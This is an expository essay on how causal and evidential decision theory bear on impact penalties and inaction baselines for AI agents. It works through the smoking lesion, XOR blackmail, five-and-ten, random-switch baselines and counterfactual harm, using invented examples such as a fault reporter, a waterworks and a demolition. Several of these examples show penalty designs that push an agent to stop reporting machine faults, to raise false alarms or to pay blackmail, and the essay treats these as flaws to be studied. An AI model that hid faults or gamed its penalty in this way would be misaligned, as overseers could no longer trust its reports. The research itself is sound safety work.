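The windshield and the pipe both depend on the action because the action affects them. A state can also depend on an action only statistically, because the action is a sign of it. The standard example is the smoking lesion, a problem from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Smokers get cancer more often only because an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), people with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion.

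A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking is worth $1,000 and has no effect on cancer. An evidential decision theorist who takes the correlation at face value abstains if the probability of cancer given smoking exceeds the probability given abstaining by more than 0.001. Even a weak correlation is enough for this. Because the lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, it only needs to be about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers.

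The example can confuse people because smoking does cause cancer. Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is then a sign of the parasite, but most people think that is no reason to refuse to pet one. Opinion is far less divided than on Newcomb's problem, so the lesion case has become a standard objection to evidential decision theory.

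Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two problems by asking what a causal decision theorist would bind herself to do in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she would bind herself to take one box, since that makes the million more likely. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, even before any cancer develops, because that would not change her chance of survival.

### An agent that reports faults

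In another invented case, an agent monitors a machine and at the end of each shift either reports a fault or stays silent. Silence is the no-op. The machine develops a fault on 5% of shifts. The agent reports 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of shifts without a fault. A fault does damage of 1,000, and for now we assume that the report comes too late to change the damage. The model used to compute R includes all these figures but not the agent's sensor readings.

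P(report) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064

P(fault | report) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

P(fault | silence) = 0.005 / 0.936 ≈ 0.005

Expected damage is 703 given a report and 5 given silence, so the evidential difference is +698. The causal difference is zero, because expected damage is 50 whether an intervention makes the agent report or keeps it silent. With a task reward of 10 for reporting and a penalty weight of 1, the agent scores 10 for a report under the causal penalty and −688 under the evidential one, so the evidential penalty makes it stay silent. The machine still breaks down on one shift in twenty, but the agent no longer tells anyone. Skyrms described abstaining from a harmless act for such reasons as "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

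In practice a report usually prevents some damage, because someone can come and fix the machine. But the evidential penalty would still penalize reporting unless each report prevented more than 99% of the damage from a fault, because expected damage given a report would have to fall from 703 to 5 for the difference to reach zero. If reports prevented half the damage, making the agent report on every shift would halve the damage, but the evidential difference would still be +346.

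The agent could also lower the penalty by becoming less reliable. If it raised false alarms on half of all healthy shifts, a report would be weak evidence of a fault, and the evidential difference would fall to 76. A designer who kept re-estimating the frequencies from the agent's behaviour would therefore reward false alarms.

An action can also reveal a bad state in the agent itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays have scrambled its hardware. Taking the best action would therefore mean that the agent has a serious hardware problem, so evidential reasoning may rank the poor action higher. An evidential penalty could discourage an emergency stop in the same way, if the model predicted that the agent would use it only when malfunctioning. The inference that the agent is malfunctioning is useful,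 like the 70% chance of a fault given a report, but it justifies sending a technician, not penalizing the agent for acting.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists deny that their theory tells anyone to give up smoking in the lesion case. They argue that the lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives them no further evidence. In technical terms, the craving screens off the act from the lesion.

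*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) recounts the thought experiment about Newcomb's problem that gave the argument its name. In it, you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. You then know what is in the box before you choose, so your choice gives you no further evidence about it.

Most decisions come with no such tickle. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has a "metatickle" available, which is the full description of her own beliefs and desires. Let C be the lesion, A smoking, S cancer and T the metatickle. Khan sets out the argument in probabilities as follows.

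The lesion affects the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once T fixes those, the lesion makes no difference to what she does:

P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

Independence works in both directions, so given T the act is no evidence about the lesion:

P(C | A, T) = P(C | not A, T)

The lesion is the only reason why smoking and cancer go together. If smoking is no evidence about the lesion, it is no evidence about cancer either:

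P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires knows T. Her chance of cancer given T may be very high, but it is the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth an extra $1,000, so an evidential decision theorist smokes too.

The derivation assumes that the agent knows what she believes and wants, and that the lesion doesn't affect her decision rule. If the lesion made people reason badly, a bad choice would be evidence of the lesion even for someone who knew all her desires. Eells replied that a rational agent will think any such influence negligible compared with whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up.

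Sjölander gives a separate reason to doubt that the correlation applies to someone who is deliberating. If everyone followed evidential decision theory with the same correct model of the population, and the lesion affected neither their theory nor their model, they would all make the same choice and the lesion would have no effect on who smokes. The same is true of a population of causal decision theorists. A correlation between the lesion and smoking must therefore come from people who choose in some other way, such as by giving in to cravings, and a careful reasoner has little reason to treat herself as a random draw from that group.

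### Replies to the defence

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Someone who can't tell how strong her desires are, or whose choices have other influences, may still face a problem like the smoking lesion. Huttegger replies that every decision theory is demanding. Causal decision theory, for example, requires probabilities for every relevant causal relationship. Huttegger argues that the fair comparison is between the best version of each theory.

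Skyrms raised a harder problem about how the agent comes to know T. Suppose she learns it by deliberating, and becomes surer of her choice as she does. In Newcomb's problem, she at first sees a strong correlation between taking one box and finding the million, so she leans towards one box. As she becomes surer of that choice, she learns more about her own attitudes and the correlation weakens. With the usual sums of money, the two options are equally good when taking one box raises the probability of the million by only 0.001. If the correlation weakens further, taking both boxes looks better and she shifts back towards that option. In Skyrms's model, she can get stuck at the point where the options are equally good, almost sure that she will take one box but never free of doubt.

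Huttegger thinks the agent stops deliberating too early, because a tie between two options is no reason to stop while her choice is still evidence about what is in the box. In Huttegger's revised model, the agent keeps learning about her own attitudes even when the options are tied, until the correlation between her choice and the contents is gone. She then takes both boxes from almost any starting point. Khan applies the same model to a problem in which each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it, and finds that the result depends on exactly how the correlation fades. So the tickle defence does not always make the two theories agree.

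Huttegger also concedes that deliberation may never uncover all the evidence. An agent may believe that hidden factors influence her choices, in addition to her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses, and that belief is not obviously irrational. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because she has to regard her own choice partly as an observer would, as a symptom of something she can't see. Even then, the correlation doesn't have to disappear completely, as long as it becomes too weak to outweigh the other reasons for acting.

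### When the agent has more information than the penalty's model

In the smoking lesion problem, the same person feels the craving and works out the probabilities. With an impact penalty, the policy, which picks an action from the agent's inputs, can be separate from the model that computes R. The tickle defence may show that an evidential agent left to its own reasoning should report the fault, but it doesn't change a penalty that a separate model calculates without the agent's inputs.

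The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Huttegger quotes, thought that a person's present choice is irrelevant, for that person, to anything in the past, but that for someone else "it can serve as a sign of the past". The agent's action can likewise serve as a sign of the past in the penalty's model.

In the fault example, a sensor reading could play the part of the tickle. Suppose that an alarm sounds on 90% of faulty shifts and 2% of healthy ones, and that the agent reports a fault when it hears the alarm. If the penalty's model includes the alarm, expected damage after an alarm is 703 whether the agent reports or not, and the evidential penalty for reporting disappears. (As with the dam controller's gauge, the agent must occasionally act against the signal.)

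But suppose the agent also has a camera. The camera is right 95% of the time, its errors are independent of the alarm's, and the agent reports only if both indicate a fault. The penalty's model still includes only the alarm. After an alarm, expected damage is 978 if the agent reports and 111 if it stays silent, because silence is now evidence that the camera showed a healthy machine. The evidential difference is +867. It would be +971 if the model also left out the alarm, so including one of the agent's two sources of information removes only about a tenth of the error. With a task reward of 10, the agent reports only if the evidential difference is below 10, which requires that the information missing from the model shift the probability of a fault by less than one percentage point between reporting and silence.

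A designer can close the gap by giving the penalty's model every input that the policy receives. This is easy when the inputs come from an alarm and a camera. It is harder when the agent reads long logs and emails, because the model would also have to infer the same things from the text as the policy does. If the policy picks up a hint in an email that the model misses, the agent's choice to report still gives the model new evidence, and the agent still loses points for it.

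The causal penalty for reporting is zero in all these cases as long as the model includes the fact that a report does not cause faults, whether or not it also includes the alarm or the camera.

### Blackmail

The tickle defence works when the agent's own motives connect the action and the bad state. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case with a different connection. An AI agent trades on the stock market and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty knows whether there is a scandal, has the agent's source code, and can predict perfectly how the agent will respond to a message. The researcher sends a message demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. In the message, the researcher explains all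 of this but does not reveal which of the two cases is actual.

Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, but a causal agent refuses because paying can't undo a scandal.

The researcher can send the evidential agent the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so the agent's expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

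Soares and Fallenstein point out that Eells's defence does not apply here. Even if the agent knows all its beliefs and desires, paying still implies that there is no scandal and refusing implies that there is one, as long as the agent is not yet certain of its reply. The researcher's rule for sending the message guarantees this. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem of the same form called XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They too conclude that the tickle defence does not help.

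The earlier example of a machine that develops a fault on 5% of shifts, with damage of 1,000, can show how an impact penalty treats such a message. An honest blackmailer who always predicts the agent correctly asks for a payment of 1. The blackmailer sends the message if either the machine has a fault or the agent will pay, but not both. The payment comes out of the task score, Y is the damage from the fault, the penalty weight is 1, and refusing is the no-op. The penalty's model includes the message.

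On the evidential reading, expected damage is 0 if the agent pays and 1,000 if it refuses. The difference for paying is therefore −1,000, and its effect on the agent's choice depends on the form of the penalty. The last row of the table instead compares each action with the start of the shift, when there was no damage.

| Evidential penalty | R for paying | R for refusing | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Choice |
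|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | −1,000 | 0 | 999 | 0 | Pays |
| One-sided | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Absolute | 1,000 | 0 | −1,001 | 0 | Refuses |
| Starting-state baseline | 0 | 1,000 | −1 | −1,000 | Pays |

Under the signed penalty, the agent gets credit for preventing a fault it did not prevent. Under the starting-state baseline, it avoids a penalty of 1,000 for a fault that was there anyway. In both cases it pays 1 on every healthy shift, and the machine develops as many faults as before. If an agent refuses to pay, the blackmailer contacts it only when the machine has a fault, so the message is a free and perfectly reliable alarm.

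The one-sided penalty avoids the trap because it gives no credit for good news. The absolute penalty also avoids it, but because paying would be very good news, which this penalty counts as a huge impact. The agent would therefore refuse even if the blackmailer offered it 500 points to say yes.

The blackmailer doesn't have to predict the agent perfectly, either. If the fault rate is 5% and its predictions are correct 51% of the time, expected damage is 3.8 lower given payment than given refusal, which is more than the payment of 1.

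With a causal penalty, the agent refuses in all four versions. Given the message, the probability of a fault is the same whether an intervention makes the agent pay or refuse, so paying just costs 1.

However, the fault reporter stays silent under all four evidential versions. Reporting is evidence of a bad state, so the signed, one-sided and absolute versions each penalize it by 698, and the starting-state baseline gives a penalty of 703 for reporting and 5 for staying silent. A one-sided evidential penalty protects the agent against blackmail but still discourages honest reports.

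Even that protection depends on refusal being the no-op. Suppose the agent's account pays all demands automatically, so the agent has to act to refuse. Paying is now the no-op and costs 1. Refusing is an action that appears to bring damage of 1,000, so the agent pays whether the penalty is signed, one-sided or absolute.

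## How can the world in which the agent did nothing be defined?

In the last blackmail example, the agent's choice depended on whether paying or refusing counted as doing nothing. Every inaction baseline needs a world in which the agent did nothing, but that world can be hard to find for an agent built to act. Its records may contain no idle days, or only idle days when something had gone wrong.

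### When inaction means a breakdown

Suppose an agent runs the pumps at a waterworks (another invented case). On one day in 10,000, a power fault hits the building, does damage of 50 and stops the agent from acting. On all other days the agent is healthy and does nothing only one time in a million. The probability of a fault, given that the agent did nothing, is

P(fault | ∅) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.99

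In ten million days, the agent would be idle about 1,010 times, and about 1,000 of those days would have power faults.

Suppose the agent considers an action that itself does damage of 50, such as flooding a cellar. A faulty agent never acts, so the expected damage given the action is 50. Given inaction, it is 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, so the evidential penalty is only about 0.5. Under an intervention, a power fault is equally likely in both worlds, so the causal penalty is 50.

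An action that causes no damage has an evidential difference of −49.5, so an absolute penalty deducts 49.5 points for it but only 0.5 for flooding the cellar. If both actions earn the same task reward, the agent floods the cellar. With a one-sided penalty, the agent chooses the harmless action, but the penalty deducts nothing for any action that causes damage below 49.5.

The error grows as the agent becomes more dependable:

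| How often the healthy agent does nothing | Chance of a fault, given inaction | Evidential penalty for damage of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 0.001 | 49.95 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 0.09 | 45.5 |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 1 day in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

If the agent never idles or breaks down, the baseline is undefined. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) avoids this by requiring whoever evaluates a decision to give every option a nonzero probability. The justification is that even someone who has inspected the decision-maker and knows all its data can't be sure that it won't change in the seconds before it decides. This defines the baseline, but a last-second change in a dependable agent is the kind of event that the power fault represents.

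### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can reason about its own program may face a stranger version of this problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The reference page *5 and 10* informally describes how it could go wrong. The agent knows that it maximises money, so it reasons that if it took the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10. It therefore takes the $5.

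Demski and Garrabrant make this precise with an agent whose program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement of this form, S, is "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

Suppose S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, because the agent does get $5. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes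 the $5.

The same argument works for an impact baseline. Suppose an agent can either press a button that does damage of 50 or do nothing, which does no damage. It presses the button if it finds a proof that pressing leads to less damage than doing nothing. It can prove, by the steps above, that pressing does damage of 50 and that doing nothing does damage of 100. It therefore presses the button, and the computed impact is an improvement of 50. Because the agent always presses the button, it never observes anything that would correct the baseline.

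According to Demski and Garrabrant, a little uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. If only a hardware failure could make the agent act differently, it will imagine the alternative as a world with a hardware failure, as with the cosmic rays and the power fault.

They are more hopeful about forcing the agent to take every action now and then, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. At the waterworks, forcing the agent to idle on one day in a hundred would lower the chance of a fault given inaction to about 1%, and the evidential penalty for flooding the cellar would be about 49.5. The agent would lose 1% of its work. If the designer records which idle days were forced, forced idling can be much rarer, because power faults are no more common on those days than on any others.

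However, an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a security guard applying for a job with an interviewer who can read the guard's source code. A single random theft might escape prediction or punishment, but the interviewer would reject a guard who stole habitually. If the pumps' agent idles on one random day, a night watchman may cover for it, but if it idled every day, the waterworks would hire an operator. Random idle days therefore give no information about the world in which the agent always idles.

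### What counts as doing nothing

An intervention avoids the division by zero. The world under do(∅) is defined even if the agent would never choose ∅, and power faults are no more common in it than usual. But the designer has to specify what the intervention changes. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate model of an AI system would contain transistors, not a single node for "the agent's action". They imagine an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. If do(∅) blanks the agent's output but leaves its processors running, both worlds contain the same heat, so it adds nothing to the penalty. If do(∅) switches the machine off, the heat counts as impact. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that nobody deployed, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings.

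Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash. Many bad manoeuvres look harmless compared with a crash. They consider how to design safe baselines for such tasks an open problem. One alternative is to compare the agent with one that always leaves the decision to a human, a baseline that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* credits to a 2021 proposal by Kosoy.

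Richens and colleagues let the designer choose any default action, and they argue that statements about harm usually imply one. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has normally just failed to do him a favour. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, so keeping them harms him. When the penalty is charged in money, an operator could abuse the freedom to choose a default by picking the one that minimises the charge after seeing it. To prevent this, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* writes the default for each action into the contract.

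### A random switch

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid these problems by basing the baseline on an event outside the agent, random noise on the wire that turns the AI on. For example, an unstable gas could have a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it is blocked. The designers want to use their AI, so they can make the probability of X almost 1. This doesn't affect probabilities conditional on ¬X, as long as the probability of ¬X is above zero.

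Because the blocking is random, conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening on it. Nothing that affects the gas also affects the damage, so

P(Y | ¬X) = P(Y | do(¬X))

At the waterworks, suppose the gas blocks the signal one time in a billion. A power fault still has a probability of 0.0001 given ¬X, and expected damage is 0.005. If the agent floods the cellar whenever it is on and healthy, expected damage given X is about 50, so the penalty is about 50, as it should be. No one has to specify a causal graph of the whole waterworks, but someone does have to make sure that the gas blocks the signal at random.

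The designer has to condition on the gas blocking the signal, not just on the AI being off. If the wire breaks one time in 10,000, then when the AI is off, the cause is almost always a broken wire, and whatever broke the wire may have done other damage.

### The agent's action once it is on

The switch defines only the baseline. To choose between actions, the agent also needs a separate forecast for each action in the world where it is on, which it can compute by conditioning on the action or by intervening on it. It must also decide whether to update the baseline using evidence from its decision.

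The fault reporter from the previous section, whose reports come too late to change the damage, shows what is at stake. Expected damage was 50 on an average shift, 703 given a report and 5 given silence. The table gives the difference between the two worlds:

| Forecast with the agent on | Baseline | Reporting | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the action | Average shift | +653 | −45 |
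| Conditions on the action | Updated on the decision | 0 | 0 |
| Intervenes on the action | Average shift | 0 | 0 |
| Intervenes on the action | Updated on the decision | −653 | +45 |

The report has no effect on damage, so the correct penalty is zero. The calculation gives zero only if it uses the same evidence about the machine in both worlds. Using a perfectly random switch and then conditioning on the agent's action gives the penalty in the first row, which is almost as heavy for honest reports as the evidential penalty without a switch.

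To update the baseline, one has to infer the machine's state from the report, and then predict what would happen to a machine in that state if the agent were off. The conditional probability P(Y | ¬X, report) can't be used for this, because an agent that never came on makes no report.

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this kind of calculation for a different purpose. Their robot is meant to give wristbands to concert-goers who are over 18, but it later earns rewards for selling drinks to people with wristbands, so it learns to give everyone one. They fix this by making the drinks reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of always checking ID. The calculation uses Bayes' rule to infer the customer's age from the robot's observations, then works out what the default policy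 would have done with a customer of that age. Handing out wristbands doesn't change anyone's age, so the robot can no longer influence the event that its reward depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event "unriggable" and prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

An impact baseline built this way would change as the agent learned about the world, but the agent could not move it by acting.

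### Startled people and second attempts

People may react simply to the AI being switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere news that an AI did something could affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy, so that every useful action would have a large impact. They suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is on. The box is meant to make the worlds with X and ¬X look alike except for what the AI decides to do, not to contain the AI.

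The world given ¬X may also be strange. If engineers calculate that the signal has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing and it then fails, they may conclude that their models are wrong and do something drastic. The baseline would then be a world in upheaval, where an agent could cause a lot of disruption without standing out.

Armstrong's solution is to send the signal through two stages. The first blocks it one time in a hundred and the second, which defines ¬X, blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal. When the AI fails to start, they will think it was the first stage with probability

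0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε)

which is 0.9999 if ε is one in a million. They therefore react as they would to a one-in-a-hundred event, which is common enough to plan for. (For an impact penalty, a single stage that fails one time in a hundred would seem to work equally well. The AI stays off about 1% of the time in either case.)

A more serious objection is that people would switch the AI on again. Suppose they restart it with probability 0.99, and the restarted AI does what the original would have done. If the AI's plan causes damage of 50, expected damage is 50 given X and 49.5 given ¬X, so the penalty falls to 0.5, just as it did with the power faults. A promise to wait three months before restarting only helps with damage that occurs within those three months. An agent could cause damage that appears later, when it would be present in both worlds.

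For this problem, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers*, without working out the details. The method subtracts from the agent's utility the amount of utility expected given ¬X. Suppose the plan earns a task reward of 10 and μ is 1. Without the subtraction, the plan scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Given ¬X, the restarted AI would earn the reward with probability 0.99, so the subtraction removes 9.9 and the score becomes 10 − 9.9 − 0.5 = −0.4. In general, if r is the probability of a restart and D is the damage, the score is

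(1 − r)u − μ(1 − r)D = (1 − r)(u − μD)

The restart now shrinks the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the agent accepts the same plans as it would if nobody could restart it. This works only if the agent expects its replacement to choose as it does. It also requires r to be below 1, because every plan scores zero if a restart is certain.

Another approach comes from the philosophy of harm, where the same puzzle is called pre-emption. Richens and colleagues discuss a case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Simply comparing Bob's outcomes with and without Alice's theft implies that she did him no harm. Richens and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still left them alone, as she actually did. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

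For the switch, this means comparing the actual world with one in which the AI stays off and nobody restarts it, which brings the penalty back to 50. The restart has to be ruled out by intervention, because conditioning on its absence would select worlds in which people had a reason not to try again, such as the company going bankrupt.

### Two forecasts or one history

So far, "the world in which the agent did nothing" has mostly meant a forecast that averages over everything that might happen. It can also mean the single history that would have unfolded if the agent had done nothing and every chance event had turned out as it actually did.

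In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed history, but Armstrong and Levinstein think it should still count as low impact, because many small things could swing an election that close. They look instead at which changes one could have predicted in advance.

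Suppose the choice of breakfast would change the winner in 2% of the ways the day could go, half the time in each candidate's favour, and that a change of winner counts as an impact of 1,000. Each candidate's chance of winning is the same with either breakfast, so comparing forecasts gives zero. Comparing histories and then averaging gives 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

The weather and many other systems are chaotic. Lindner and colleagues explain that if the penalty compares single histories in such an environment, it becomes large for almost anything the agent does. With a high penalty weight, the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer deter real side effects, because it doesn't distinguish them from chaotic changes. This is tolerable if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, set off the chaos, but not if walking across a room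 does. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since the agent can then trace more of the consequences of each step. Describing the world more coarsely doesn't solve it, because a change in the weather is still visible in a coarse description. They therefore proposed averaging over outside disturbances, but as far as they knew, no one had turned this idea into a working method.

Another advantage of forecasts is that the penalty still applies to effects the AI can predict. If the AI could read the voter well enough to know that apricots would elect Alice, serving them would change its forecast of the result from Bob to Alice, and the penalty would be 1,000. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that the limits of prediction will separate small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones in this way. This works only if the penalty's model can predict as well as the policy can. An agent that could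 predict voters better than the model could would be able to swing elections without penalty.

### What forecasts miss

The case for comparing histories is that harms and benefits can cancel in a forecast. Recall the two treatments from Richens and colleagues, one that cures 60% of patients and one that cures 80% but kills the rest:

| Share of all patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
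| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Comparing survival forecasts cannot distinguish the two treatments. Only the second does counterfactual harm (the 10% in the last row), and Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer the first.

Counterfactual harm also leaves out losses that would have happened anyway. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever weight it puts on variance. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as effects of its own actions. An assistant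 that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, never reduces the expected return, and it makes the trade if its aversion to harm is strong enough.

The difference can matter in practice. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Choosing a dose slightly below the one with the largest average benefit reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

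Computing what would have happened on the same occasion takes three steps. *WhatIf* (2026) applies this method to robots that handle objects. It first infers the hidden conditions, such as mass, friction and any disturbance, from what actually happened. It then changes the action, and finally predicts the result under the same conditions.

But this requires information that forecasts don't contain. Suppose damage has a probability of 0.5 whether the agent acts or not. A hidden coin might decide the outcome regardless of what the agent does. Or the action might reverse the result of the coin, causing damage on half of all occasions and preventing it on the other half. Every forecast and the result of every randomised trial would be the same in both cases. *WhatIf* states the general point that two causal models can imply the same effects for every intervention, and so the same average effects,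 but different effects on individual occasions.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, confront this directly. They subtract from an agent's reward a multiple of the harm rate, the probability that an action turns out worse for an individual than a reference action would have. To calculate it, they have to assume a correlation ρ between the two outcomes for the same individual. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

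Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 13% if ρ is 0.9 and 0.02% if ρ is 0.99. No amount of data on outcomes can determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

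### A separate choice

A forecast can come from conditioning or from intervening, so choosing between forecasts and histories does not settle whether a penalty is causal or evidential. Comparing histories always involves an intervention, because the comparison is with what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. One still has to choose whether to average over all occasions or only those on which the agent takes the action.

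In the earlier dam example, the absolute penalty for opening the spillway is different in each of the four combinations. Opening it reduces damage by 60 in a storm and increases it by 5 on a dry day. Storms occur on 10% of all days and on half of the days when the controller opens the spillway.

| | Causal: action set from outside | Evidential: action treated as news |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two forecasts | 1.5 | 21.3 |
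| Compare histories day by day, then average | 10.5 | 32.5 |

Richens et al. and Li et al. both assume that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, so the causal and evidential columns agree in their examples and only the rows differ. For the fault reporter, comparing histories gives zero in both columns because the report doesn't change what happens on any shift. Of the four combinations, only the evidential comparison of forecasts can penalise an action that has no effect.

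## What if someone has already predicted the agent's action?

In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is a prediction of the agent's own choice, and someone has already acted on that prediction. This hidden state depends on what kind of agent is choosing, unlike a storm, a machine fault or a lesion.

An impact penalty can have the same structure, as in this invented case. An agent can demolish a derelict building, and a civil defence office has forecast whether it will. The office's forecasts are right 95% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Yesterday the office moved 1,000 people out of the district if it expected a demolition, and nobody otherwise. The demolition itself displaces one more person, the building's resident caretaker. Y is the number of displaced people, the task reward for the demolition is 10, the penalty weight μ is 0.1, and the no-op is doing nothing.

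If the agent acts, the expected number of displaced people is 0.95 × 1,000 + 1 = 951. If it does nothing, the expected number is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The evidential penalty is the difference, 901. The causal penalty is 1, because the agent's action cannot change what the office did yesterday.

| Penalty | R for acting | Score for acting | Choice | Displaced people, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
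| Causal | 1 | 9.9 | Acts | 951 |
| Evidential | 901 | −80.1 | Does nothing | 50 |

The effect on the treated is 1 and the selection term is 900. In the fault reporter example, the evidential penalty stopped the reports, but the machine broke down just as often. Here, the last column suggests that agents that abstain end up in a much less disrupted district. Whether the designer can take credit for that depends on how the office makes its forecasts.

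### Adding a random switch

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which random noise keeps the AI off, does not resolve the disagreement. The office makes its forecast before anyone knows whether the signal got through, so the evacuation happens whether the AI is on or off.

Suppose the designer updates the baseline on the agent's decision. If the agent acts, the office probably expected it to, so the baseline contains 950 displaced people and the penalty is 1. If the agent does nothing, both worlds contain 50 displaced people and the penalty is zero. Under these penalties, the agent chooses to act.

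Suppose instead that the designer freezes the baseline at even odds of an evacuation, which means 500 displaced people, but still conditions on the action in the world with the AI on. Acting then costs |951 − 500| = 451 and doing nothing costs |50 − 500| = 450. The agent acts again, because a reward of 10 easily covers the extra penalty of 0.1. (This is for an absolute penalty. A one-sided penalty charges nothing for abstaining, so the agent abstains.)

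The even odds matter a lot. With an absolute penalty, the agent acts if the frozen baseline gives the evacuation a probability above about 45%, and otherwise does nothing. A designer who expects the agent to act might set the probability at 95%. The penalty is then 1 for acting and 900 for abstaining, so the agent acts, as the designer expected. A designer who expects it to abstain might choose 5%. The penalty is then 901 for acting and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstains, again as expected.

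### Comparing decision rules

The evacuation counts as the agent's impact only if the baseline is a world in which the office had no reason to expect a demolition. Constructing that baseline requires changing the agent's decision rule as well as its present action.

MacDermott and colleagues represent such changes with mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph for this case has the agent's decision D, the forecast P and the outcome Y. A mechanised graph gives each variable an additional parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable depends on its other causes. The mechanism of D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, and the mechanism of P is the office's forecasting method, written P̃. Leaving out the mechanism of Y, the arrows are

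D̃ → D → Y  and  D̃ → P̃ → P → Y

The decision rule affects the outcome along both paths. Setting the action with do(D = a) cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the forecast stays as it was and only the caretaker's move counts. Setting the rule leaves both paths open. A policy-level penalty can therefore be defined as the size of

E[Y | do(D̃ = d)] − E[Y | do(D̃ = d_∅)]

where d is the agent's rule and d_∅ is the rule of always taking the no-op. With an office that responds to the agent's rule, "always demolish" leads to 951 displaced people and "never demolish" to 50. The policy-level penalty is 901, the same as the evidential one.

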